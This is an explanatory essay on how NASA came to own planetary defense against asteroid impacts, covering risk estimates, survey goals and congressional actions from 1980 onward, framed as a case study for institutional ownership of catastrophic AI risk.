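# How NASA Came to Own Planetary Defense, and What the Case Offers for Catastrophic Risk from AI

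## Asteroid impacts as a hazard without an owner

Near-Earth objects (NEOs) are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth's orbit, usually defined as within about 45 million kilometres, a little under a third of the distance from Earth to the Sun. Most are fragments from collisions between asteroids, and occasionally one hits Earth. Planetary defense means finding the hazardous ones, warning of impacts, deflecting the object where possible and preparing for the damage. In the United States this work centres on NASA, which has run a Planetary Defense Coordination Office (PDCO) since January 2016. *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* (Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg, 2022), NASA's own history of the subject, calls planetary defense a "new responsibility" for the agency.

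Until the 1990s, no part of the US government was responsible for dealing with the risk of asteroid impacts. Governments now face a comparable question about who should be responsible for catastrophic risk from AI, meaning the possibility that advanced AI systems cause deaths or loss of human control on a national or global scale. The asteroid case is worth studying because an institution already exists and its record is long enough to judge.

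### What impacts of different sizes do

More than 100 tons of rock and dust fall on Earth every day, nearly all of it in pieces too small to reach the ground. The damage from a larger object depends mainly on its energy. At a given speed and density, energy grows with the cube of the diameter, so an object twice as wide carries about eight times as much. The figures below are NASA's, as given in *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (2014), a report by the agency's independent internal auditor, the Office of Inspector General. A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT.

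| NASA's label | Diameter (metres) | Impact energy (megatons) | Average interval (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-altitude break-up | under 30 | under 5 | 1–50 |
| Tunguska-like event | over 30 | over 5 | 250–500 |
| Regional event | over 140 | about 150 | 5,000 |
| Large sub-global event | over 300 | about 2,000 | 25,000 |
| Low global effect | over 600 | about 30,000 | 70,000 |
| Medium global effect | over 1,000 | over 100,000 | 1 million |
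| High global effect | over 5,000 | over 10 million | 6 million |
| Extinction-class event | over 10,000 | over 100 million | 100 million |

The average interval between impacts gives the odds of one in any period, and those odds don't rise with the time since the last impact. An average interval of 5,000 years means roughly a 1 in 50 chance per century, and an interval of a million years means 1 in 10,000.

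On 15 February 2013 an 18-metre object exploded about 23 kilometres above the Russian city of Chelyabinsk with the force of 30 atomic bombs, blowing out windows and injuring more than 1,000 people. The Inspector General's report cites research estimating that such events happen every 30 to 40 years, mostly over ocean. A somewhat larger object, perhaps a few tens of metres across, exploded over Tunguska in Siberia in 1908 and damaged more than 2,000 square kilometres of forest. The same explosion over New York City might have killed hundreds of thousands of people, according to *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), a study Congress requested from the National Research Council, the research arm of the US national academies.

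A 140-metre object may well survive the fall through the atmosphere and strike the ground. NASA's figure of 150 megatons is about ten times a common estimate for Tunguska. Such an impact could wreck a region, and the number of casualties would depend almost entirely on where the object fell.

An asteroid about one kilometre wide may be large enough to have global effects. The National Research Council's 2009 *Interim Report on Near-Earth Object Surveys and Hazard Mitigation Strategies* describes a fireball the size of a continent and a crater about fifteen times as wide as the asteroid, or else a devastating tsunami. Most estimates put the threshold for worldwide catastrophe at 1.5 to 2 kilometres, but experts chose 1 kilometre to be cautious. Geologists have linked no extinction to craters of this size. The fear is that harvests would fall sharply, perhaps for several years, in a civilization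 that depends on a few crops and on intricate networks to distribute them. A great many people would starve, though the species would survive.

A 10-kilometre object struck the Yucatán Peninsula in Mexico about 66 million years ago, left a crater some 200 kilometres across and probably wiped out the dinosaurs.

These intervals are rough. The table gives a million years for objects over 1 kilometre, yet the text of the same audit gives "several hundred thousand years" for objects over a mile, which are larger and should arrive less often. For objects over 300 metres, the table gives 25,000 years, while the National Research Council gave 100,000. The jump from 70,000 years to a million between two neighbouring rows also looks too steep to reflect how often impacts really happen. These discrepancies don't change the general conclusion that impacts that could damage a whole civilization are very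 unlikely in any one lifetime.

### Four jobs, and four tests of an owner

Planetary defense consists of four jobs, all of which appear in NASA's description of its planetary defense office. Finding means searching the sky with telescopes, calculating the orbits of objects, and measuring their properties. Astronomers track progress by survey completeness, the share of the estimated number of objects above a given size that they have catalogued. Warning means telling governments and the public that an object may hit, with the best estimate of when and where. Deflecting means changing the object's path so that it misses Earth, for example by ramming it with a spacecraft. Responding means evacuation, shelter and relief when the object is going to hit anyway.

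Auditors and engineers often call both deflection and response "mitigation". It is better to keep them separate, because deflection needs people who fly spacecraft, response needs people who run shelters, and the US government employs them in different agencies.

Astronomers can predict an asteroid impact and still have too little time to deflect the asteroid, as the case of 2014 AA shows. The NASA Office of Inspector General recounts that a survey team in the American Southwest spotted this small asteroid in the early hours of 1 January 2014. Two groups independently calculated its orbit and correctly predicted that it would enter the atmosphere that day, most likely off West Africa at about nine in the evening, US Eastern time. The object was 2 to 3 metres across and harmless. Had it been a hundred times wider, twenty hours' warning would have allowed some evacuation but no deflection.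 Deflection depends on finding the object years or decades ahead, which is why so much of the history of planetary defense concerns telescopes.

To own a hazard is a stricter matter than to work on it. An owner is a named body with a duty to deal with the hazard, the authority and resources to do so, and someone to answer to for the result. That makes four tests:

- Duty: a law, order or directive names the body, so that doing nothing counts as a failure.
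- Authority: the body can make the decisions the job requires, or can get them made, including decisions that bind other agencies.
- Resources: it has money, staff and equipment that it can rely on from one year to the next.
- Answerability: someone outside it, such as a congressional committee or an auditor, can demand an account of what it did.

A city fire department passes all four tests. Many arrangements pass only one or two and can be mistaken for ownership. An agency may have excellent telescopes but no duty to look for asteroids, or a legal duty but no money to carry it out. The tests apply to each job separately, since one agency might find an asteroid and another might stop it.

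### Why nobody owned the hazard in 1980

Around 1980, several American agencies each had part of what planetary defense would need. NASA explored the planets and also paid for some astronomy. It was interested in asteroids as objects of science, and even that interest was recent. The Space Review's *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* (2022), a review of the NASA history, dates the start of the first major search for near-Earth objects to 1973.

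In 1980 the Air Force watched for missiles and tracked satellites, but nobody had asked it to look for asteroids. It turned out to have the best tools for finding them. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory later used satellite-tracking technology to search for asteroids, with Air Force and NASA money. Its program made more than half of all near-Earth asteroid discoveries between 1998 and 2004, according to the National Research Council.

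The National Science Foundation funded research and supported observatories, including the Arecibo radar dish in Puerto Rico, but running a warning service was not part of its job. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), then a year old, dealt with floods, hurricanes and other disasters that happened often enough for officials to be familiar with them. On the four tests, NASA and the Air Force had some resources, but no agency had a duty to address the asteroid hazard, so none could be held accountable for neglecting it.

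Ignorance only partly explains why the hazard had no owner. Clark Chapman's *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998) traces the basic idea to the Harvard astronomer Fletcher Watson, who wrote in 1941 about the danger of an asteroid a few miles wide. In the late 1960s, a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked out what people might do if the asteroid Icarus were going to hit Earth. The students published their conclusions, but nothing followed. Chapman, an astronomer who took part in many of the later events, writes that the exercise took place in a political vacuum.

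The nature of the hazard was part of the reason no agency owned it. Agencies tend to acquire duties after disasters, and the worst impact in modern history had flattened a nearly empty forest. Impacts also pose what the National Research Council calls the "zero times infinity" problem, in which a probability close to zero multiplied by a loss close to infinite gives officials very little to plan with. Averaged over long periods, the expected deaths per year are comparable to those from some familiar natural hazards, but they would be concentrated in rare events, so officials do not see victims from year to year.

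### The Alvarez paper and the Snowmass workshop

On 6 June 1980 the journal *Science* published *Extraterrestrial Cause for the Cretaceous-Tertiary Extinction* (Alvarez et al., 1980). Luis Alvarez, a physicist with a Nobel prize, wrote it with the geologist Walter Alvarez and with Frank Asaro and Helen Michel of the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory. They had originally wanted to know how long a layer of clay near Gubbio in Italy had taken to settle. The layer is about a centimetre thick and lies between limestone from the age of the dinosaurs and the limestone that came after. Iridium, a metal that is rare in Earth's crust and much more common in meteorites, drifts down in cosmic dust, so the amount in the clay might show how long the layer had taken to form.

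The boundary clay contained far more iridium than the team expected. Of the 28 elements they measured across the boundary, 27 rose and fell in much the same way, while iridium increased about thirtyfold. Two other clay layers from just below the boundary had no detectable iridium, so clay did not concentrate the metal by itself. Samples from Denmark and New Zealand showed increases of about 160 and 20 times at the same point in the geological record, which ruled out a purely local cause.

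"Extraterrestrial Cause for the Cretaceous-Tertiary Extinction" proposed that a large asteroid had struck Earth and thrown about 60 times its own mass into the air as pulverized rock. It suggested that some of the dust stayed in the stratosphere for several years and spread worldwide, and that the resulting darkness stopped photosynthesis and caused food chains to collapse. Four separate estimates put the asteroid's diameter between 6 and 14 kilometres. The iridium was strong evidence of an extraterrestrial event, but the paper presented the darkness as a hypothesis. Geologists accepted the impact more widely after 1991, when they recognized the crater in Yucatán.

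In the same month, the NASA Advisory Council, a panel of outside advisers, held a retreat on Martha's Vineyard to look for new themes for the agency. One subgroup, which included Barney Oliver of Hewlett-Packard, proposed that NASA investigate the danger from asteroids and comets. *Asteroid collision threat to Earth*, in the New Zealand *Press* of 29 April 1981, reported that the council wanted a "project spacewatch" to track asteroids and, if need be, send spacecraft with hydrogen bombs to deflect them. The council also suggested a practice mission to an asteroid that would come near Earth in 1985.

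Chapman looked for evidence that the Alvarez work on the dinosaurs' extinction had prompted NASA's study and found none. The council's report did cite the extinction theory by 1981, so NASA's interest probably arose separately and was then strengthened by the more vivid extinction theory.

NASA's study was a workshop titled "Collision of Asteroids and Comets with Earth: Physical and Human Consequences", held at Snowmass, Colorado, in July 1981. The National Research Council counts it as the first NASA-sponsored NEO workshop. Eugene Shoemaker, the geologist who had helped to prove that Meteor Crater in Arizona was an impact scar, chaired it. Astronomers, geologists, aerospace engineers and weapons experts attended. A core group, including Chapman, estimated the hazard in terms that allowed comparison with other natural disasters. Others discussed how to search for dangerous objects and how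 to destroy one with nuclear explosives. The group concluded that there was a small but real chance of a civilization-threatening impact, far larger than Tunguska but far smaller than the one that killed the dinosaurs.

Over the following months the participants wrote a 90-page draft report, which NASA intended to release but never did. Chapman later interviewed Shoemaker, other members and William Brunk, the NASA official in charge, and concluded that the main reason was that Shoemaker had taken on too much and did not finish. Some suspected NASA of burying the report because it was controversial. George Wetherill of the Carnegie Institution had worried that talk of nuclear weapons in space would unsettle Cold War politics, and Chapman found that this dispute had caused some delay. Chapman is not a detached witness, but he had no obvious reason to prefer his explanation to one of suppression.

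The first official study of the hazard was thus shelved simply because one scientist was too busy. If an agency had been responsible for dealing with impacts, it would have needed the report, and some committee would have asked where it was. Instead, the findings reached readers through Shoemaker's 1983 review article and a popular book by Chapman and David Morrison in 1989.

Even much later, scientific attention had not by itself given the hazard an owner. By 2001 NASA had an office for coordinating asteroid searches, but Chapman, Durda and Gold (2001), in *The Comet/Asteroid Impact Hazard*, found no formal links between the astronomers who would discover a threatening asteroid and the agencies that might deflect it. They reported Brian Marsden's remark that he had no idea who in the US government would be receptive to news of an impending impact. Marsden was director of the Minor Planet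 Center, which collects sightings from astronomers around the world.

### Authorization and appropriation

Congress can give an agency a duty without the money to carry it out, because it does the two things in separate laws. An authorization act assigns an agency work, and can create a program, set a goal and a deadline, and include a suggested budget. An appropriation act provides the money. Different committees write the two kinds of act, and one can pass without the other. In terms of the four tests, authorization supplies duty and often authority, while appropriation supplies resources.

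Asteroid surveys have lacked dedicated funding more than once. According to the National Research Council, House appropriators gave the NASA search $1.6 million for fiscal year 1999. NASA awarded multiyear grants, but the line disappeared from later bills and the agency had to find the money in other programs. In 2005 an authorization act directed NASA to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. Four years later, the council found that the administration had not requested new funds to meet this goal and that Congress had not provided any.

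### Main steps, 1980 to 2026

NASA's *Supporting Documents*, a public list of laws, policies and studies, includes many of the steps from 2003 to 2023.

- 1980: Alvarez and colleagues publish the impact theory of the dinosaur extinction.
- 1981: NASA holds the Snowmass workshop.
- 1990: A House committee directs NASA to study how to detect and deflect asteroids.
- 1992: A NASA workshop proposes the Spaceguard Survey, a worldwide network of six search telescopes.
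- 1994: A House committee asks NASA for a plan to catalogue threatening objects larger than 1 kilometre within ten years.
- 1998: Congress directs NASA to find 90 percent of those objects within ten years, and NASA opens a NEO Program Office.
- 2005: Congress sets the 140-metre goal.
- 2007: NASA reports to Congress on survey and deflection options.
- 2008: Congress tells the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to recommend who should be responsible for asteroid threats.
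- 2010: OSTP writes to the Senate on the subject, and a NASA Advisory Council task force recommends how NASA should organize for planetary defense.
- 2013: The Chelyabinsk explosion injures more than 1,000 people.
- 2014: NASA's Inspector General publishes a critical audit of the NEO program.
- 2015: A working group on emergency response to impacts receives its charter.
- 2016: NASA establishes the PDCO.
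- 2021: The federal government issues a report on emergency protocols for an impact threat.
- 2022: NASA's DART spacecraft deliberately hits the small asteroid Dimorphos to test deflection.
- 2023: The White House and NASA each issue a planetary defense strategy and action plan.
- 2025: NASA's Inspector General audits planetary defense again.
- 2026: NASA is still building NEO Surveyor, the infrared space telescope meant to meet the 140-metre goal.

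## How the risk was estimated

An impact large enough to kill a quarter of humanity may come once in 500,000 years, while floods and earthquakes kill people every year. Officials who had to decide what an asteroid search was worth needed a way to compare these risks. From the early 1990s, scientists offered them a single figure, the average number of deaths per year that impacts would cause over a very long period. The survey goals that Congress later wrote into law were based on figures of this kind.

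### The formula

The calculation sorts near-Earth objects into classes by size and adds up the expected deaths from each class:

E = Σ fᵢ × dᵢ × (1 − cᵢ)

E is the expected number of deaths per year. For each size class i, fᵢ is the number of impacts per year, dᵢ is the average number of deaths per impact, and cᵢ is survey completeness, so 1 − cᵢ is the share of the class that astronomers have not found. NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003) gives a detailed version of this calculation. A team of astronomers and military specialists wrote it under Grant Stokes of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory.

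The first input is the number of objects, most of which nobody had seen. Astronomers estimated it in three ways. They counted craters on the Moon. They calculated what fraction of all asteroids a given telescope should detect, and scaled up from the number it found. They also measured how often a telescope detected asteroids that were already in the catalogue. If half of its detections are already catalogued, the catalogue is about half complete. The team fitted these results with a simple rule, in which halving the diameter multiplies the number of objects by about five, and estimated that there are about 1,100 near-Earth objects larger than 1 kilometre.

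To estimate impact frequency from the number of objects, the team considered only the potentially hazardous ones, the roughly one-fifth of the total whose orbits come within 7.5 million kilometres of Earth's. On average, each has about 8.4 chances in a billion of hitting Earth in any year.

Damage was harder to estimate. For blasts over land, the team took the radius of destruction from earlier calculations, converted it to a share of Earth's surface, and multiplied that share by a world population of 6 billion. For ocean impacts, it used estimates of how many people live low enough and close enough to the shore for a tsunami to reach them. For global effects, it assumed that an object of about 1.6 kilometres would kill 10 percent of humanity, and added ten percentage points for each larger size class, up to 90 percent at 10 kilometres.

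For example, the team's model had about 36.4 hazardous objects in the 1.6-kilometre class. Multiplying by each object's annual chance of impact, 8.4 in a billion, gives 0.000000306 impacts per year, or one every 3.3 million years. Each impact would kill 600 million people, so the class would account for about 184 deaths per year if astronomers had found none of the objects. The team expected 24.6 percent of them to remain undiscovered in 2008, which leaves about 45 deaths per year.

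| Diameter | Main damage | Objects | Years between impacts | Average deaths per impact | Deaths per year if none found | Share unfound in 2008 | Deaths per year remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | Blast on land | 24,900 | 4,800 | 34,000 | 7 | 99.6% | 7 |
| 1.6 km | Global | 36 | 3.3 million | 600 million | 184 | 24.6% | 45 |
| 2.5 km | Global | 12 | 9.7 million | 1.8 billion | 187 | 4.8% | 9 |
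| 5 km | Global | 2 | 50 million | 3.6 billion | 73 | 0% | 0 |

Large objects, which cause the global effects, are the easiest to find, so the estimate fell most for global effects, which had accounted for most of the expected deaths. Over all size classes, the team's central estimate for global effects dropped from 1,011 deaths per year with no objects found to 88 in 2008. The estimate for land impacts dropped only from 61 to 51, and the one for tsunamis from 182 to 156. The tsunami figures include everyone in the path of the water, most of whom would escape. The team used these figures as a stand-in for property damage and suggested that perhaps a tenth of those people would die. If only that tenth is counted, expected deaths from all three causes fell from about 1,090 per year to about 155.

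### Why a catalogue lowers the figure

Searching lowers the expected number of deaths without changing any asteroid's orbit, because much of the initial impact probability reflects ignorance about particular orbits. Before astronomers find an asteroid, they can assign it only the average chance of impact for its class. Once they have tracked it long enough to calculate its orbit, they can project its path about a century ahead and see whether it comes dangerously close to Earth. Almost none do. The team expected the catalogue to include about 27 objects of the 1.6-kilometre class by 2008. The chance that any of them would hit Earth within a century was about 1 in 40,000, so astronomers could expect to rule out all of them.

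Finding an asteroid on a collision course, however, would raise the estimate enormously. If nobody could do anything about it, the rare bad discoveries would balance the many reassuring ones, and the search would on average save no lives. The formula leaves out every object found because the team assumed that astronomers would discover a dangerous one years or decades ahead, in time for someone to deflect it. The fall in expected deaths therefore depends on a working means of deflection as well as on telescopes.

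The team counted a warning of days or months as saving lives but not property, because it allows time for evacuation but not deflection. They counted a catalogue entry as saving both.

### From 2,500 deaths a year to 91

The first official estimate was much cruder. *Hazard of Cosmic Impacts*, a chapter of NASA's 1992 workshop report *The Spaceguard Survey*, compared only two kinds of impact. It assumed that a global catastrophe would happen once in 500,000 years and kill a quarter of humanity, which gives each person a 1 in 2 million chance of dying from one in any year. With about 5 billion people alive, that meant an average of 2,500 deaths per year worldwide, including 125 in the United States. Impacts like Tunguska, assumed to happen once in 300 years, added an average of only 150 deaths per year worldwide.

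The chapter also estimated that a Tunguska-sized object would hit an American urban area about once in a million years. By its estimates, a global catastrophe was more likely than the destruction of an American city, and this was the main argument for searching for the large objects first.

Clark Chapman and David Morrison, the NASA astronomer who had chaired the Spaceguard study, made the argument in *Nature* in 1994. Ball's *Beware bolts from the blue* reported their conclusion that a person is about as likely to die from an impact as in an air crash. *The Impact Hazard* (Morrison, Chapman and Slovic, 1993), a companion chapter written with the psychologist Paul Slovic, set out the method in more detail. They calibrated blast damage against the flattened forest at Tunguska and assumed that the devastated area grows with the two-thirds power of the energy, so that eight times the energy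 flattens four times the area. At the average population density of the world's land, a blast like Tunguska's would kill about 14,000 people, although most such blasts would hit nobody.

Morrison and colleagues then repeated the calculation across the whole range of impact energies. Tunguska-like impacts accounted for tens of deaths per year, large tsunamis perhaps for hundreds, and impacts just above the threshold for global catastrophe for a few thousand. An impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs might kill everyone, but it is so rare that it added only about 50 deaths per year. They estimated the lifetime chance of dying from an impact at about 1 in 20,000, with a range from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100,000.

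They ranked this risk to an average American above the risk from earthquakes, floods or severe storms. The ranking is doubtful for floods, which killed an average of 142 Americans a year between 1966 and 1989, more than the 125 in the Spaceguard estimate for global impacts. Their stronger argument was that other natural disasters have an upper limit. Rock can store only so much strain before it breaks, and the atmosphere can hold only so much water, but asteroids and comets come in sizes large enough to kill everyone.

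By 2003 the estimate for global catastrophes, before any allowance for objects found, had fallen from 2,500 deaths per year to about 1,000. The tables from NASA's team imply that the average catastrophic impact would still kill a little under a quarter of humanity. The estimate fell because such impacts were now expected less often, about once in 1.4 million years, partly because astronomers had cut their count of kilometre-sized asteroids from the traditional 2,000 or so. After this correction to the science, the catalogue of known objects brought the estimate down further, to 88 deaths per year.

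The best-known estimate is 91 deaths per year, from the National Research Council's 2010 report. It came from Alan Harris of the Space Science Institute, who had also served on the 2003 team. The charity evaluator GiveWell cites it as an update of NASA's earlier projection of roughly 150 deaths per year for 2008. The council included it in a table of expected deaths from various causes. Scientific American's *Competing Catastrophes* lists some of the others: 3 to 7 from sharks, 2,500 from firearms accidents, 36,000 from earthquakes, a million from malaria and 1.2 million from traffic. The Space Review pointed out that 91 is a long-run average and that there are no significant deaths from impacts in recorded history.

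Even this simple table was disputed. The draft included the World Health Organization's estimate of 150,000 deaths per year from climate change, but the steering committee removed it. *Minority Opinion* (Boslough 2010), a dissent printed in the report, records that one of the committee's reasons was to avoid a distracting debate about climate. Nobody's estimate of the asteroid risk depended on that row. But officials judge from a table like this how much to worry about asteroids mainly by comparing them with the other risks listed, and the committee chose which risks to list.

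*Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) derives a new impact frequency for objects of 140 metres and larger from NEOMOD2, a model of the near-Earth population. It finds that such an object is more likely to hit Earth than an individual is to be struck by lightning. As the paper makes clear, this compares the chance of an impact anywhere on Earth with the chance of a strike on one person. By the 2003 team's figures, an object of about 160 metres would devastate roughly a hundred-thousandth of Earth's surface. The chance that it kills any particular person is far smaller than the chance that it hits Earth, so the lightning comparison does not overturn the low ranking of 2010.

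### Why 140 metres

NASA had asked the 2003 team how small an object was worth searching for. The team aimed to eliminate 90 percent of the remaining risk from objects under 1 kilometre. It simulated surveys of increasing power and found that a survey would meet this target if it catalogued 90 percent of objects at least 140 metres across. Such a survey would also find about half of the hazardous objects down to 50 metres, and nearly all of the large ones not yet found. The number of people affected per year, including those in the path of a tsunami, would fall from about 300 to fewer than 30.

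The 140-metre threshold came from the risk curve, which depended heavily on tsunamis, though rocky objects also begin to reach the ground intact at about this size. In the team's tables, objects under 140 metres cause about half of the expected deaths from land impacts (30 out of 61) but hardly any of the tsunami damage. If tsunamis are less dangerous than the team estimated, a larger share of the risk comes from small objects that a 140-metre survey would often miss.

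The tsunami estimate was also shaky, ranging from 59 to 379 people affected per year. The team cited the planetary scientist Jay Melosh's argument that waves from small impacts would break at the edge of the continental shelf and lose much of their force. It replied that the 140-metre result barely changed between its low, central and high estimates of the hazard. But the team raised or lowered land and tsunami damage together in those estimates, so it did not test the case in which only tsunami damage was overstated.

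The team then asked whether the search was worth the money. It valued a life at 1.6 million dollars by scaling an American figure of about 7 million down to average world income. It put property losses at 98,000 dollars per person affected, equal to twenty years of average world output per head. To estimate the benefit of a catalogue, the team multiplied the share of objects found by the lives and property at stake. It then compared this benefit with the cost of building a search system and running it for ten years.

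Systems that could meet the goal within 20 years would cost $236 million to $397 million. Nearly every option the team examined, including cheaper ones, would pay for itself in its first year of operation. A one-metre telescope in low Earth orbit, for example, would cost $223 million and return about 21 times that in ten years.

These returns are overstated in some respects, because the team counted the full value of every loss that a catalogue might prevent but not the cost of the spacecraft needed to prevent it. Boslough (2019) notes that the costs in such an analysis are fairly simple to estimate, while estimating the benefits requires someone to put a value on the losses. Still, the conclusion holds under much harsher assumptions. If the only benefit is avoiding the 155 or so expected deaths, the hazard costs about 250 million dollars a year, and a search that removed most of it would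 repay its cost within a few years.

The calculation is less helpful for deciding how far the search should go. Among the new systems, a single one-metre telescope in Hawaii, at 32 million dollars, gave the best return, because cheap telescopes quickly find the large objects that account for most of the risk. The ratio of benefit to cost easily justified some search, but the 140-metre threshold also depended on the team's earlier decision that 90 percent was the right share of the risk to remove.

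### The dispute over expected values

The figure of 91 deaths per year is a long-run average, not the toll of any actual year. NASA's 2003 team simulated impacts across a map of the world's population and found that only about a quarter would kill anyone through blast. It estimated that a blast would kill at least one person about once in 1,500 years, and more than a million people about once in 70,000 years. A hazard that kills a billion people every 11 million years has the same average as one that kills 91 every year, but a society can absorb 91 deaths a year and might not survive a billion at once. The Spaceguard chapter had called the annual figure artificial because it strictly applies only if the world's population and other causes of death never change.

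Morrison and colleagues reported that experts' judgments of risk tend to follow expected deaths, while laypeople also give weight to dread, whether anyone can control the hazard, its potential for catastrophe and the threat to future generations. These are real differences between hazards. Expected deaths work best as a guide to narrow choices, such as which telescope to build, where the options involve the same kind of loss. They are a much weaker guide to whether a government should spend its next million on asteroids or on malaria.

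One alternative is to treat the value of humanity as infinite, but this can't set a budget for preventing any particular catastrophe. Any chance of extinction would seem to justify any expense, so the same reasoning would justify unlimited spending on every conceivable cause of extinction at once. *Defending the Only Home That We Have Ever Known* observes that cost-benefit methods begin to break down for improbable catastrophes that could end in extinction.

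The threshold for global catastrophe is a more practical problem, because small changes in it greatly change the total. The Spaceguard chapter put it somewhere between 0.5 and 5 kilometres. The 2003 team's estimate of the global deaths remaining in 2008 ranged from 3 to 695 per year. In a NASA presentation, Mathias (2019) described the agency's standard model of global effects as based entirely on assumptions and not tied to any specific physics.

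In *Uncertain human consequences in asteroid risk analysis and the global catastrophe threshold* (2018), Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, argues that without good data analysts should consider a wide range of human consequences and policy should err on the side of safety. He proposes that policy treat global environmental effects as possible for asteroids 100 metres or more in diameter.

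By July 2014, NASA had found about 95 percent of the objects over 1 kilometre, according to its Office of Inspector General, but only about 10 percent of the asteroids over 140 metres. The argument about the threshold is usually considered less important now that nearly all the larger objects have been found, because it hardly matters whether the threshold is 1 kilometre or 2. It still matters if Baum's boundary is anywhere near right, because most of the smaller asteroids had not been found.

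Baum sets a second boundary at 1 metre, for the danger that a government mistakes an exploding asteroid for a nuclear attack. The formula leaves this danger out. Morrison and colleagues had earlier found no public record of such an explosion adding to tension during the Cold War. They noted that surveillance satellites could identify natural explosions, but that many countries with emerging nuclear forces had no access to the data. An object about 4 metres across enters the atmosphere every year or so, and none has started a war, which suggests that the chance per event is very small. No planned survey would catalogue objects of that size, so the remedy is to identify explosions quickly and publicly.

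The formula also counts only people alive at the time of the impact, so it treats human extinction as several billion deaths. That is why impacts the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs contribute only about 50 deaths per year to the 1993 estimate, far less than the smaller impacts near the threshold. If the formula also counted the future lives that extinction would prevent, and there were a hundred times as many of those as people now alive, the 50 would become about 5,000, and the largest impacts would rank first.

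Astronomers ruled out the largest asteroids early on. By 1993, they knew of none on an Earth-crossing orbit that could cause a disaster on the scale of the dinosaurs' extinction. A common argument is that natural hazards are unlikely to wipe out humanity now because they have not done so in all its history. In *Assessing natural global catastrophic risks*, Baum (2022) finds flaws in that argument and concludes that the natural risk of global catastrophe may be significantly larger than earlier analyses suggested.

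Giving weight to future generations would also change what to look for. Long-period comets arrive from the outer solar system with perhaps months of warning. The 2003 team estimated that they make up about 1 percent of the total impact risk, and recommended spending the money on asteroids instead. But the team also thought it possible, perhaps even likely, that these comets cause most of the impacts large enough for mass extinction. For someone mainly concerned with the survival of the species, that 1 percent may matter more than the risk from all the 140-metre asteroids together, and a catalogue of asteroids does almost nothing to reduce it.

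## The survey goals set by Congress

A search for the largest near-Earth asteroids was worth far more than it would cost, even on cautious assumptions. Congress or its committees asked NASA for such a search, or for steps towards one, in 1990, 1994, 2005 and 2022. NASA made its own commitment in 1998.

Not all of these instructions were legally binding. A House committee can put a request in the report that accompanies a bill. The request is not law, but agencies usually take it seriously because the same committee will write their next bill. An act can impose a duty, set a goal, or express the "sense of Congress", which is only advice.

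| Year | Instruction | Legal force | Money attached | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Hold workshops on finding and deflecting asteroids | Committee request | None | NASA held them |
| 1994 | Catalogue all objects over 1 km within ten years | Committee request | None | No commitment until 1998 |
| 1998 | Find 90 percent of objects over 1 km by 2008 | NASA's own commitment | A few million dollars a year | Met about three years late |
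| 2005 | Survey objects of 140 m and larger, and find 90 percent by 2020 | Duty to run the survey, with the percentage as a goal | None named | Missed |
| 2022 | Continue NEO Surveyor and report every year | Duty to continue, with priority only as advice | None named | Telescope under construction |

### The 1989 near miss and the first request

In March 1989 an asteroid a few hundred metres across passed Earth at less than twice the distance of the Moon. Astronomers found it about a week later and called it 1989 FC. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics cited the near miss in a 1990 paper urging the government to study how to find and stop such objects. That September the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology asked NASA to hold two workshops, one on finding asteroids faster and one on deflecting or destroying them.

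The request did not bind NASA and came with no money for telescopes, but NASA held both workshops. The detection workshop finished its report, *The Spaceguard Survey*, in January 1992. According to a summary by the NASA Office of Inspector General, the report concluded that objects over 1 kilometre posed the greatest hazard and that a comprehensive survey could find most of them within a decade. The Snowmass report of 1981 had remained a draft because nobody was waiting for it, but a House committee was waiting for this one and had it about sixteen months after asking. The committee did not get the survey, because NASA never built the six telescopes that the workshop proposed.

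The near miss seems to have influenced Congress, because the engineers cited it and the request came within eighteen months. But it didn't determine what NASA would look for. The object was well under 1 kilometre across, so the survey that the workshop recommended could have met its target without finding 1989 FC. Congress followed the workshop's estimates of expected deaths, which were higher for larger and rarer objects.

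### The Jupiter impacts and the 1994 request

In March 1993 Carolyn and Eugene Shoemaker and David Levy discovered a comet that Jupiter's gravity had already pulled apart. More than twenty fragments hit the planet between 16 and 22 July 1994, leaving dark marks, some about as wide as Earth. Because astronomers had predicted the impacts more than a year in advance, much of the world was watching.

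The House science committee issued its report on NASA's next authorization bill on 3 August, twelve days after the last impact. In it, the committee asked NASA to catalogue within ten years the orbits of all comets and asteroids over 1 kilometre that cross Earth's orbit. The timing suggests that the impacts on Jupiter helped prompt the request, but its terms came from the scientists. Both the 1-kilometre threshold and the ten-year period match the findings of the 1992 workshop, which reported more than a year before anyone saw the comet.

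The bill never became law, and the request came without funding. The target was also a poor one, because NASA could never have shown that it had found *all* the objects when nobody knows exactly how many there are. Many comets take thousands of years to return to the inner solar system, so a ten-year search would have missed most of them however good its telescopes were.

### NASA's commitment of 1998

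In May 1998 NASA told a House subcommittee that it would find 90 percent of near-Earth asteroids over 1 kilometre within ten years. No act of Congress contained this goal, though accounts often describe it as a direction from Congress. Interest in asteroids was also high that spring because astronomers had briefly thought in March that the asteroid 1997 XF11 might hit Earth in 2028, and because the film *Deep Impact* opened in May.

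The new commitment replaced "all" with a percentage, so from 1998 anyone could check NASA's progress against the estimated total.

NASA also opened a NEO Program Office at its Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California. The office, which had six employees in 2014, refines the orbits of newly reported objects and publishes the chance that any of them will hit Earth. A single program executive at NASA headquarters, rather than the JPL office, awarded the grants and oversaw the telescopes. The budget was about $4 million a year from 2002 to 2009, enough for fewer than 20 projects.

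Even so, the search went well. Edward Weiler, NASA's head of space science, told a House hearing in October 2002 that the agency's six search teams had found more than 600 of about 1,000 large asteroids and were ahead of schedule. LINEAR, the Lincoln Laboratory program that used Air Force satellite-tracking technology, deserves much of the credit. The teams passed 90 percent in about 2011, about three years late. By July 2014 astronomers knew of 862 near-Earth objects about 1 kilometre across or larger, which NASA estimated was about 95 percent of the total.

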